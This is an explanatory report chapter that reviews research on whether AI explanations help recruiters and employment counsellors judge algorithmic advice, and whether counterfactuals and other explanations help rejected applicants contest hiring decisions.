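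Mishra and colleagues ran their own experiment with 240 people, who judged the prices of used cars with advice that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made their decisions more accurate, but there was no measurable improvement in their ability to spot wrong advice. They followed more of both the right and the wrong advice, which is enough to raise accuracy when advice is right that often.

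Some participants also saw the two assessments behind the advice, one based on the car's photos and the other on its specifications. The researchers chose cars for which the advice was no more accurate when the assessments agreed than when they conflicted. People still followed the advice more often when they saw the assessments agree, but seeing them conflict didn't change their decisions. Recruiters could make a similar mistake with JobMatchAI's matching formats.

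### A field experiment in job centres

Experiments with house prices, used cars or online volunteers differ greatly from a counsellor's work with job seekers. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on counsellors doing their ordinary work at a public employment service in the EU, from October 2019 to June 2020.

Counsellors there have to estimate each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment, which means being involuntarily out of work for a year or more. To help them, the researchers trained an XGBoost model that gave a probability and a category of low, medium or high risk. Counsellors could keep the category or replace it with their own, and they rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

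The researchers randomly assigned six job centres to two groups. In three centres, with 79 counsellors, forecasts came with SHAP explanations. In the other three, with 77 counsellors, forecasts showed only the category and the probability. Each explanation listed six factors: the six that raised the risk most for a high-risk forecast, the six that lowered it most for a low-risk forecast, and three of each for a medium-risk forecast.

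Wan and colleagues expected problems when counsellors interpreted a factor differently from how the model used it. To find such factors, they looked only at the centres without explanations. One analysis identified the characteristics associated with a high-risk forecast, and another identified those that led counsellors to raise or lower a forecast. The results conflicted on college education, as the model tended to give graduates a higher risk, other things being equal, while counsellors tended to lower it.

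The main results concern 5,728 high-risk forecasts. When college education was not among the six factors, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without. When it was, they were about 14 points less accurate. (For the centres without explanations, the researchers worked out which factors the screen would have listed.)

The damage was greatest when counsellors changed the forecast, so the explanations seem to have led them to reject good advice rather than rely too much on the model. Having college education on the list also made counsellors more confident when they kept the forecast and less confident when they changed it. They may have overruled the model despite doubting their own judgement.

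### Conflicting representations

Wan and colleagues explain this by supposing that a counsellor has two simple pictures of unemployment: their own, in which a degree helps people find work, and the one they attribute to the model after seeing its output. Without an explanation, the second picture is vague, and the counsellor may not notice that the two conflict. An explanation that lists "college education" among the reasons for a high risk makes the conflict obvious.

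The counsellor then concentrates on the degree and gives too little thought to the other five factors and to what the jobseeker says. Wan and colleagues call this causal overattribution, meaning that one factor gets too much of the credit or blame. In their simplified summary of the model, college education had a weight of only 0.127, compared with 0.518 for being over 56 and 1.163 for receiving a social integration subsidy. Yet college education was the characteristic most strongly associated with counsellors' decisions to lower a forecast. Counsellors may have been overturning forecasts because of a factor that usually had little effect on the forecasts.

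Mistaken beliefs about graduates are unlikely to explain this result on their own, because counsellors in both groups presumably held much the same beliefs, and those without explanations did fairly well on these cases. When counsellors without explanations changed a high-risk forecast, accuracy was about 43 points lower in ordinary cases, but only about 16 points lower in cases where college education would have been on the list. With explanations, the drop in the latter cases was about 28 points. This suggests that counsellors had some ability to pick out the graduates who would find work, and that the explanations made them worse at it.

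These comparisons between changed and unchanged forecasts need care, because counsellors chose which ones to change after seeing the explanation. A more basic problem is that there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so the analysis can't easily rule out that the three with explanations were already different. The extra harm from showing college education is more convincing than the overall drop of 3.5 points because it compares different cases within the same centres, though the graduates at one centre may not resemble those at another. The pandemic also began partway through, and the counsellors' optimism about graduates might have been more accurate in a normal year.

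Wan and colleagues accept that a conflict like this could improve decisions if counsellors had information that the model lacked, but argue that an employment service can't tell in advance whether it will. They propose explaining to counsellors how developers trained the model and why a degree might raise the risk of long-term unemployment, giving the system more information about what counsellors believe, letting counsellors and the system exchange arguments about the evidence, and showing counsellors where their own and the model's predictions were wrong. Counsellors in the experiment got no feedback on their accuracy. The last proposal is probably the easiest to carry out, though slow, because it takes a year to find out whether a forecast of long-term unemployment was right.

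### Knowledge that the AI lacks

People are most useful as a check on an AI system when they know something it doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They asked 752 people online to act as hiring managers and predict which candidates an employer would hire. A formula determined the right answers from ratings of education, experience and personality fit, giving the most weight to personality fit.

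The researchers first trained participants by showing them ten past hiring decisions. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw only ratings for education and experience, the same information the AI had. The researchers then repeated the training with a third rating, personality fit, which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. Participants also saw this rating in the next 20 rounds, and were told that the AI still didn't have it.

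In each round, participants made a decision alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned money for each correct answer at both stages. Some saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking", while the rest watched a brief or extensive version of the AI's reasoning appear. The reasoning was edited from the output of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extensive version gave three lines of argument for the same recommendation, and the brief version gave only the first.

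| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra human knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

In all three groups, participants agreed with the AI much less once they knew that it lacked a rating, and their accuracy rose considerably. But among those who saw the reasoning, agreement fell less and accuracy improved less. Shortening the reasoning made no clear difference to how much people agreed with the AI.

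The shortfall of two or three points slightly overstates the harm. Chen and colleagues found that seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when deferring to the AI was sensible. People who saw it therefore started higher and had less to gain, so not all of the shortfall comes from neglecting their own knowledge.

Still, in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning drew people towards the AI even though everyone had decided first and been warned that the AI lacked the rating for personality fit. Advocates of oversight often suggest that people should commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", a family of methods that make people think before they accept advice, among the few with a positive effect. The explanation on the screen was a fluent argument from education and experience, with no reminder of the missing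 rating. A better explanation might end with "This recommendation does not take account of your interview", although the experiment didn't test that.

The participants' private information was correct, and they had seen examples of how much it mattered. In real hiring, a recruiter's feeling that someone would fit in may be wrong, or may matter less than the recruiter thinks. The participants were also not professional recruiters. Chen and colleagues think that experts could be more confident in their own knowledge or more easily persuaded by reasoning in the jargon of their field.

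### Explanations that look fair

Many people want explanations in hiring so that recruiters can catch discrimination. A recruiter who sees that gender affected a recommendation could override it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this on a task from online recruitment, which was to work out someone's occupation from a short biography.

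In one study, 600 people read 14 biographies and judged whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI's recommendation was right for eight of the biographies. Its six errors all followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw the most influential words highlighted by LIME, each group for a different model. One model used only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone got the same recommendations. Both models were simple enough for the highlighting to be faithful to them.

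Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with the job-related words and 58.0% with the gendered ones, and these differences were not statistically significant. People overrode the AI more often when they saw gendered words, by 4.5 percentage points compared with the job-related group, according to Gallaga's summary for the University of Texas, *When Should Humans Override AI?*. But they overrode more good recommendations as well as more bad ones, and the ratio of helpful to harmful overrides didn't improve.

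Participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when its explanations highlighted job-related words and 2.54 when they highlighted gendered words. Those who thought it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it fairest. Participants who gave lower ratings made more overrides of every kind, but they were no better at judging when to override. The researchers asked about fairness only after the task, so the results don't prove that a sense of unfairness caused the overrides.

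Explanations that showed gendered words spread errors more evenly between men and women, but the total number of errors stayed about the same. Without explanations, participants mislabelled 41.3% of women professors as teachers, but only 21.9% of men professors, a gap of 19.3 percentage points before rounding. With gendered words, the gap fell to 9.7 points. Participants had become suspicious of any recommendation that matched a stereotype, so they labelled more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not this was right.

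An employer might reasonably welcome that. If a system's mistakes mostly hurt women, spreading them more evenly has some value even if nobody gets better at finding them. But it is worrying that explanations with job-related words widened the gap. That model's errors were just as stereotyped as the other model's, and the job-related words seem to have reassured people. The same could happen with the shortlisting model. "Career gap" sounds like a legitimate reason, and a recruiter who reads it will probably not ask whether most of the people with gaps are women.

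Explanations could still help people judge a model as a whole. A participant who noticed that a model relied on "husband" and "wife" had learned something useful about it, even though this didn't show which of the 14 recommendations were wrong. Someone with the authority to withdraw the model could act on that. Explanations of Ribeiro and colleagues' religion classifier were useful in the same way. The case for using explanations to spot bad reasons is therefore stronger for auditors than for recruiters deciding one application at a time.

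### Human review at Jobindex

All of these experiments compare people who got explanations with people who didn't. Two 2026 studies of how recruiters work with AI in practice don't make that comparison, so they don't isolate the effect of explanations. They are useful for judging how much human review can achieve, with or without explanations.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses records of 58,765 jobs handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters find candidates for employers in a database of over 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, they have started each job with a list of 100 candidates recommended by an algorithm. They can look through the list and then run their own searches, or skip it. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from the recruiters.

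Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 is parity, and 0.8 means a woman was 80% as likely as a man to be selected.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
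| – of these, chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| – of these, found in later searches | 0.876 |

The algorithm alone did worst, and recruiters who combined it with their own searches did best. When recruiters chose from the algorithm's list, they contacted a more balanced group than its top recommendations, and their later searches were more balanced still. Kaya and Bogers also found that balance improved as candidates got more attention, from appearing on the screen to being contacted.

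However, recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed. The algorithm's top recommendations were already slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters looked (0.710) than for all jobs (0.699), so the mix of jobs may account for part of the recruiters' better result. The ratio also compares all women and men in the database, not just those qualified for a particular job, so a low figure could partly reflect which occupations had vacancies. Nor does a higher figure show that recruiters picked better candidates.

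The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reports an experiment in which HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The Lab concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The two results may be compatible. Jobindex recruiters could use a search engine to look through the whole database, and much of the improvement came from candidates they found themselves. A manager who can only accept or reject a recommendation can't do this. Jobindex recruiters also had to produce a list of people to contact, so they couldn't simply approve a score. Explanations might add to these advantages, but an employer could let recruiters look beyond the recommended candidates without explaining anything.

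### Recruiters' sense of control

Recruiters may also underestimate how much AI affects their decisions. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who used generative AI at work. Most were sure that they made the decisions and that the AI only helped with minor tasks. But they also described using it to write job descriptions, choose interview questions, set the criteria for scoring answers and summarise what candidates said.

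One recruiter said she could "almost blindly" send the candidates approved by an AI agent to interview, but still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome. Another didn't think she had to double-check which applicants her filter removed. A third passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes choices before anyone thinks of them as decisions.

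These are recollections from a small group, and the researchers didn't measure whether the AI had made anyone's decisions worse. The interviews also don't show that explanations would have changed these habits. But they do reveal a problem, which is that explanations can only help a recruiter who has something independent to check them against. Suppose an AI tool rates a candidate as weak on teamwork, and the recruiter checks this against an interview summary from the same tool. If the tool missed the candidate's best example, the summary will probably leave it out too, and the explanation will look correct. To catch the mistake, the recruiter would have to open the transcript, which AI summaries let people skip.

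Many of the recruiters had no real choice about using these tools, because their managers wanted them to use more AI or because they had started receiving too many applications to manage. Some worried about losing skills, a risk that Surati and colleagues consider particularly severe for junior staff. A recruiter who has never taken their own interview notes may find it hard to tell when a summary is poor. But Kaya and Bogers cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

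Several interviewees had responded to the large number of AI-polished CVs by relying more on "vibe checks" and their sense of who would suit the company's culture, which they saw as the part of the job that AI couldn't do. These impressions correspond to the personality rating in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has checked whether they predict anything, and one recruiter admitted that they left a lot of room for bias. If an explanation persuaded a recruiter to set such an impression aside, the recruiter would use less of what only they knew, but might make a better decision.

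## Whether explanations help people contest decisions

Recruiters can only correct the mistakes they notice, and a rejected applicant may notice different ones. The applicant knows whether the software got their dates right and what they were doing during a career gap. An explanation could prompt them to supply information that neither the model nor the recruiter had.

Sceptics argue that an explanation alone seldom gets a decision changed. An applicant may receive an accurate explanation but have nobody to send an objection to, or may learn that the employer applied its rule correctly and intends to keep it.

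### What a challenge requires

To challenge a rejection, an applicant needs to know:

- that a system scored the application;
- what information it held about them;
- which factor decided the case;
- what standard the employer applied;
- who can change the result.

For the applicant who scored 75 in the invented shortlisting model, this would mean learning about the recorded gap, the 15-point deduction and the threshold, and being told who can correct the record or make an exception. Explanation tools mostly identify the deciding factor. The employer has to provide the rest, which doesn't require advanced technology.

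*The explanation dialogues* treats understanding how the model works and why it reached its decision as a precondition for contesting that decision. This seems too strong for factual errors, since someone with a wrongly recorded employment gap only needs to see the record. It is more convincing when the record is right and the person disputes the rule applied to it.

Non-experts also connect explanations with appeals. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said an American participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020). Another pointed out that an explanation might show that you have no reason to appeal.

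### How software finds a counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations look well suited to challenges because they identify something that would have changed the outcome. Software usually finds one by searching for the smallest change to a person's data that gets them over the threshold:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is the altered version, f is the model's score, t is the threshold and d measures how far apart the two versions are. For the applicant who scored 75, removing the certificate lowers the score to 45, removing the experience lowers it to 55 and removing the career gap raises it to 90. Only the last change puts the score above the threshold of 80, so the explanation is "Without the career gap, you would have made the shortlist."

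Someone with a certificate, no experience and a gap scores 55, and no single change is enough. A simple search would try each change, keep the best one and continue from there. Adding experience raises the score to 75 and removing the gap raises it to 70, so the search would add experience first and then remove the gap, bringing the score to 90.

The smallest change may be impossible to make. Designers can restrict the search to feasible changes, but they also have to consider what else each change would affect. Suppose an applicant with experience and no employment gap scores 60, and learns from the software that a certificate would raise this to 90. If they leave work for 14 months to study for it, they will have an employment gap and score 75.

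### Advice and grounds for a challenge

Researchers use "recourse" to mean advice on how to get a better result next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse from information that someone can use to demand that an employer review, correct or rerun a past decision. This information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

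Counterfactuals that help applicants improve their chances often don't help them contest a decision, and vice versa. Nobody can remove a past career gap, so a search limited to feasible changes would find nothing for the applicant on 75. But to object, they need to know that the gap counted against them. They would also need to know if race, sex or age did, though advice tools sensibly leave these out because people can't change them to suit an employer.

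An applicant who is told "Without the career gap, you would have made the shortlist" could raise several objections, depending on what they know. If there was no gap, the data are wrong. If they spent the time on parental leave, they can argue that the employer should not penalise it, and that the rule probably disadvantages women. If they did unpaid work in the same field, they can argue that the usual reasons for treating gaps as a bad sign don't apply to them. An applicant who took the time off to travel would get the same explanation but may have no grounds to object.

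Huang and Grote illustrate this with Kyle Behm, who was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. He had bipolar disorder, and reports from earlier jobs indicated that it had not affected his work. A counterfactual could have shown that a better test result would have got him an interview, but his case for contesting the rejections also depended on those reports and on the link between the disorder and the test. Another candidate with the same score might not have had such evidence.

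Most rejections also have more than one true counterfactual. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer would have hired Kenji if he had had another year's experience, or if he had been white. The software would report the extra year if that counted as the smaller change. An employer could also choose to report it to hide discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to use the counterfactual about race even if it isn't the smallest change.

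A model might reject a Black woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but accepted as a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore means testing every combination of characteristics as well as each one separately. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, that takes 1,023 tests per applicant.

Huang and Grote propose letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. This would stop the employer from choosing the only explanation the applicant sees. It would also use what applicants know, and the case worker could help the many who wouldn't know what to ask. The proposal is untested, and it assumes that the system makes the decision alone. If a recruiter has the final say, the applicant also needs the recruiter's reasons.

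For data errors, Huang and Grote recommend the much simpler step of showing people the record and asking whether it is correct. A counterfactual exposes a mistake only if it happens to include the faulty entry.

### Counterfactuals from Belgian employment data

In *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability*, Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira, Goethals and colleagues (2023) tried the method on data from VDAB, the Flemish public employment service. They trained a model on about 1.4 million skill profiles, with 5,000 possible skills, qualifications and languages. The model predicted how many vacancies a set of skills would fully or partly satisfy, and they counted the top 10% as having a high "job reach".

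They described five uses for counterfactuals:

- explaining a recommendation by listing the skills without which the system would not have made it;
- helping people decide whether to trust the model;
- meeting legal duties to explain;
- advising job seekers on which skills to acquire;
- combining many people's results to find out which skills an employment service should teach.

In the last use, adding the four skills that appeared most often in counterfactuals for IT jobs moved 70.5% of profiles into the high-reach group, compared with only 5.1% for the four skills that employers requested most.

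For individual profiles, the search needed an average of 3.33 changes and 56 seconds. Up to four of its suggested changes reversed 97.6% of unfavourable predictions, compared with 25.0% for the four inputs that SHAP ranked highest and 6.6% for LIME's. The comparison favours the search because it looks for changes that reverse the prediction, and the other two methods don't. Still, anyone who uses a feature-importance list to work out what would have changed the result will often be wrong.

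None of the five uses is contesting a decision. The researchers suggest a further use that comes closest, checking whether protected characteristics change a prediction, but they did not try it on the data. They also did not test the explanations with people, so the study can't show whether a job seeker would understand a counterfactual, which some HR managers found difficult, or whether following the advice would get anyone a job.

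### What job seekers and counsellors asked

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude and colleagues let people question a researcher about the Austrian profiling algorithm. Some asked, unprompted, about contesting decisions. A counsellor asked what the options for correction were. A job seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis of them and asked whether they would have a right of appeal.

The 12 people who considered the algorithm asked 28 questions about its inputs, and they asked most of these questions before the researcher gave them a list of suggestions. The answers could give people grounds to object. One counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant, learned that it partly stood for where a person lived, and called it "quite discriminatory". Across both systems in the study, nine of the 24 participants became more confident in their decision, but only four rated their understanding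 higher afterwards and six rated it lower.

For *Better Together?*, the same research group gave 43 people printed cards with questions and answers about the algorithm. Eight groups totalling 31 people took part, and the other 12 people worked alone. They started with four cards and could request 32 more, covering the data and the system's workings, use and context. Cards on context were the only kind that every group and individual requested. Participants particularly valued the ones explaining that job seekers could not contest the system's decisions.

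Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about Harald, a fictional job seeker. Two were about whether he could change his stored data and whether he could appeal. People working alone averaged 3.2 correct answers and those in groups 2.2. The two groups made up of current and former job seekers averaged 1.5, slightly below the 1.7 expected from guessing. One member of these groups compared the cards to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the context.

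These numbers are small, and the other groups included counsellors and job trainers, who started with an advantage. But the people most likely to need an appeal benefited least from the explanations. A job seeker who worked alone got three answers right, so the group setting may have been part of the problem.

One group's discussion of Harald's data shows how easily people can confuse correcting a record with changing their lives. The group was asked whether Harald could change his record, for example to correct it. One participant went through the entries and decided he couldn't change his age or sex, but could get married, have children or switch careers. The group answered yes without settling whether he could have a mistake corrected.

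The explanations did help people challenge the algorithm as a whole. Thirteen participants changed their vote on whether to introduce it, seven to no and six to yes. One had supported it until he read that care duties counted only against women, and two others in his group also changed their votes. Another group was troubled by a card comparing two job seekers, whose scores looked odder together than either would have alone. The system gave a woman with a degree who worked in IT a 30% chance of employment, but gave a male cleaner who had only completed compulsory schooling 52%.

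### Identical CVs with different scores

Someone who challenges a decision assumes that the same application would get the same result again. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested this assumption using free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria (*Technical Annex*, 2026). Two staff members acted as both employer and applicant. They created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then submitted the same CV to all ten listings for each role.

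Privacy International published the results in July in *Humanless Resources?*. On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Scores also varied when the researchers sent the same CV to a single listing ten times. Manatal was more consistent with the technologist's own CV, giving it 28% in eight cases out of ten, but it gave a version written by ChatGPT both 55% and 78%. Talenteria's automated video interviews were also inconsistent, scoring identical scripted answers for the legal officer role between 4.9 and 6.0.

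The researchers then set Talenteria to reject any application scoring below 6. Two of the legal officer applications scored below 6, but the software left them unsorted instead of rejecting them. It rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83, but not others with the same score.

Both platforms gave employers written summaries of each candidate's strengths and weaknesses but did not show how they converted these into a score. When the researchers added a language requirement to a Manatal listing, the match score rose from 60% to 70% with no on-screen explanation, even though the CVs listed no language qualifications.

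Some of the reasons were still specific enough to dispute. According to one Talenteria summary, the candidate had under three years' relevant experience and needed seven for a higher score. An applicant could check this against their CV. In another test, a candidate listed several programming languages, including C++, Python and Rust, and got one star out of four. The stated reasons were that Java and C# were missing and that some of the candidate's languages were not on the expected list. A candidate who saw this could reasonably object that knowing an extra language is not a weakness. However, the summaries were for the employer, and Privacy International found no information on either company's website about how candidates could challenge a score.

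Talenteria (2026) replied that AI assessments may vary somewhat, but so do those of qualified recruiters. It said it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5, made its scoring criteria more specific to each job, and let recruiters override scores. Manatal did not respond. The tests covered only two people's CVs, and the current products may be more consistent. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, so an applicant who appeals a month after being rejected may face a different scoring system.

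### Explaining an unstable score

Suppose a CV scores above the threshold in eight runs out of ten, but the applicant is rejected because the employer used one of the other two. The employer explains that the applicant has too little experience. This may be true, but the same experience was enough in the other eight runs. The lack of experience explains why the score was close to the threshold, but the applicant was rejected because of chance variation between runs.

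Counterfactuals have the same weakness. If an extra year of experience raises a score by 0.3 points, but rescoring the same CV can change it by more than a point, a single comparison is weak evidence of the extra year's effect. The employer would have to score both versions many times to estimate it.

An explanation of an unstable score is more helpful when the score is far from the threshold. The technologist's CV never scored above 3.3 on Talenteria, so with a threshold of 6 it should have failed every time, and a reason for its low scores would have been useful.

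Borderline applicants have good grounds to challenge a score that changes from run to run, but they can't see the changes because they normally apply once. An employer could score each CV several times and use the average. Averaging nine independent runs cuts the typical random error to a third. A recruiter could also read every application near the threshold, which would help these applicants more than a better explanation would.

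Talenteria is right that recruiters vary too. Privacy International replies that people can at least explain their reasoning, but the reason a recruiter gives may also differ from the real one. The stronger reply is that the problem is easy to measure in software, so employers have little excuse for not checking.

### The three formats as grounds for a challenge

The table compares how well each format would equip the applicant on 75.

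| | Feature importance | Decision visualisation | Semantic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data held | Names the input, but may omit the recorded dates | The same, unless the labels include the dates | Can state the dates |
| Deciding factor | Gives −15 for the gap, though the certificate may have a larger number | A waterfall can show the gap taking the score below 80 | Can state that the gap prevented shortlisting |
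| Standard applied | Missing | A threshold line or decision tree can show it | Can state the rule |
| Main danger | The baseline makes another factor look decisive | The order of the bars hides the moment when the score crosses the threshold | A false reason leads to the wrong objection |

Semantic explanations have an advantage because an applicant can quote them in a letter and answer them with evidence. None of the formats includes contact details unless the employer adds them, which is also easiest in words. But a semantic explanation is only as reliable as its source, so a reviewer should also have the scores and the original record. Visualisations are most useful for disputing the decision rule, which a decision tree shows directly.

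Little evidence shows which format best helps people contest decisions. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared styles of explanation in three experiments and concluded that there may be no best one. But they measured how just a decision seemed to people, and a style that makes a decision seem just might discourage a justified complaint. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that organisations could design explanations to make challenges less likely. It also notes that a counterfactual is unlikely to contain enough information to contest a decision in court.

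### Gaming, secrecy and patterns across applicants

Employers may object that applicants will use explanations to game the system. Huang and Grote take this concern seriously, partly because people who are already privileged are better placed to do it. But keeping the criteria secret doesn't prevent gaming. Privacy International's researchers produced CVs by pasting the job listing into ChatGPT, and these outscored the researchers' own CVs on both platforms, even though one of the generated CVs had a placeholder where the degree should have been. Talenteria denies favouring AI-written CVs but accepts that a CV tailored to the wording of a listing may look like a closer match.

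How much gaming matters also depends on the input. An applicant who learns that the certificate would raise their score and then gets one has done what the employer wanted, but the employer would need to check dates to catch an applicant who learns about the gap and hides it. Neither case is a reason to withhold an explanation from someone disputing a decision about a CV they have already submitted.

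Confidentiality is a better objection to unlimited "what if" questions than to a single explanation. Eight questions would be enough to copy every decision the shortlisting model can make. Copying a real model would take many more, but Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira and colleagues warn that people can use counterfactuals to copy a model, and sometimes to identify individuals in the data. Limiting the number of questions reduces both risks, but it also makes the applicant less likely to find the question that matters. In the EU, a company that claims trade secrecy may still have to show the material to a court or regulator.

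The most serious limitation of explanations is that some bias shows up only across many applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor's algorithms. About 26% of applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on their group under US employment law. Earlier research found very little adverse impact because it pooled all of the vendor's data, which hid the differences at individual positions.

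A rejected candidate could have a completely faithful explanation of their own score and still not learn any of this, because they would need figures for everyone who applied for that position, which only the employer or vendor is likely to have. Conversely, as Huang and Grote point out, a model may treat groups equally on average and still reject a particular person because of their race, and a counterfactual could reveal that.

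Bommasani and colleagues found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than would have been if the decisions had been independent. Winning an appeal against one employer may not help an applicant much if the same vendor's software also screens their other applications.

### Appeals and reversals

No published experiment appears to have given rejected applicants different explanations and then counted how many appealed or how many decisions the employer reversed. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) complains that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves and don't relate them to the right to contest. She argues that people also need to know why an organisation developed and introduced the system. Job seekers and counsellors asked similar questions about the Austrian algorithm.

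The experiments closest to this question measure whether people think a process is fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites one in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), people consider an appeal less fair if the original decision-maker hears it. These findings support offering appeals and having someone new review them, but people can consider an appeals process fair even if it never changes a decision.

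A good explanation may also fail to persuade the reviewer. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) showed counterfactuals to eight US judges using a tool that assesses defendants before trial, and the counterfactuals did not change the judges' decisions. There were only eight judges, and they were not hearing appeals, but a hiring manager could react the same way. "You would have shortlisted me without the gap in my work history" is a weak argument to someone who thinks the gap should count. Proof that the gap was parental leave, or never happened, gives the manager a reason to reconsider.

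An experiment on appeals would need to count justified appeals separately from the rest. Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 people, 50 of them because of an error. With a standard rejection letter, 100 people appeal, including 10 of the 50. With an explanation, a copy of their data and a named contact, only 70 people appeal, but they include 35 of the 50. Appeals fall by 30%, yet the employer could correct more than three times as many errors.
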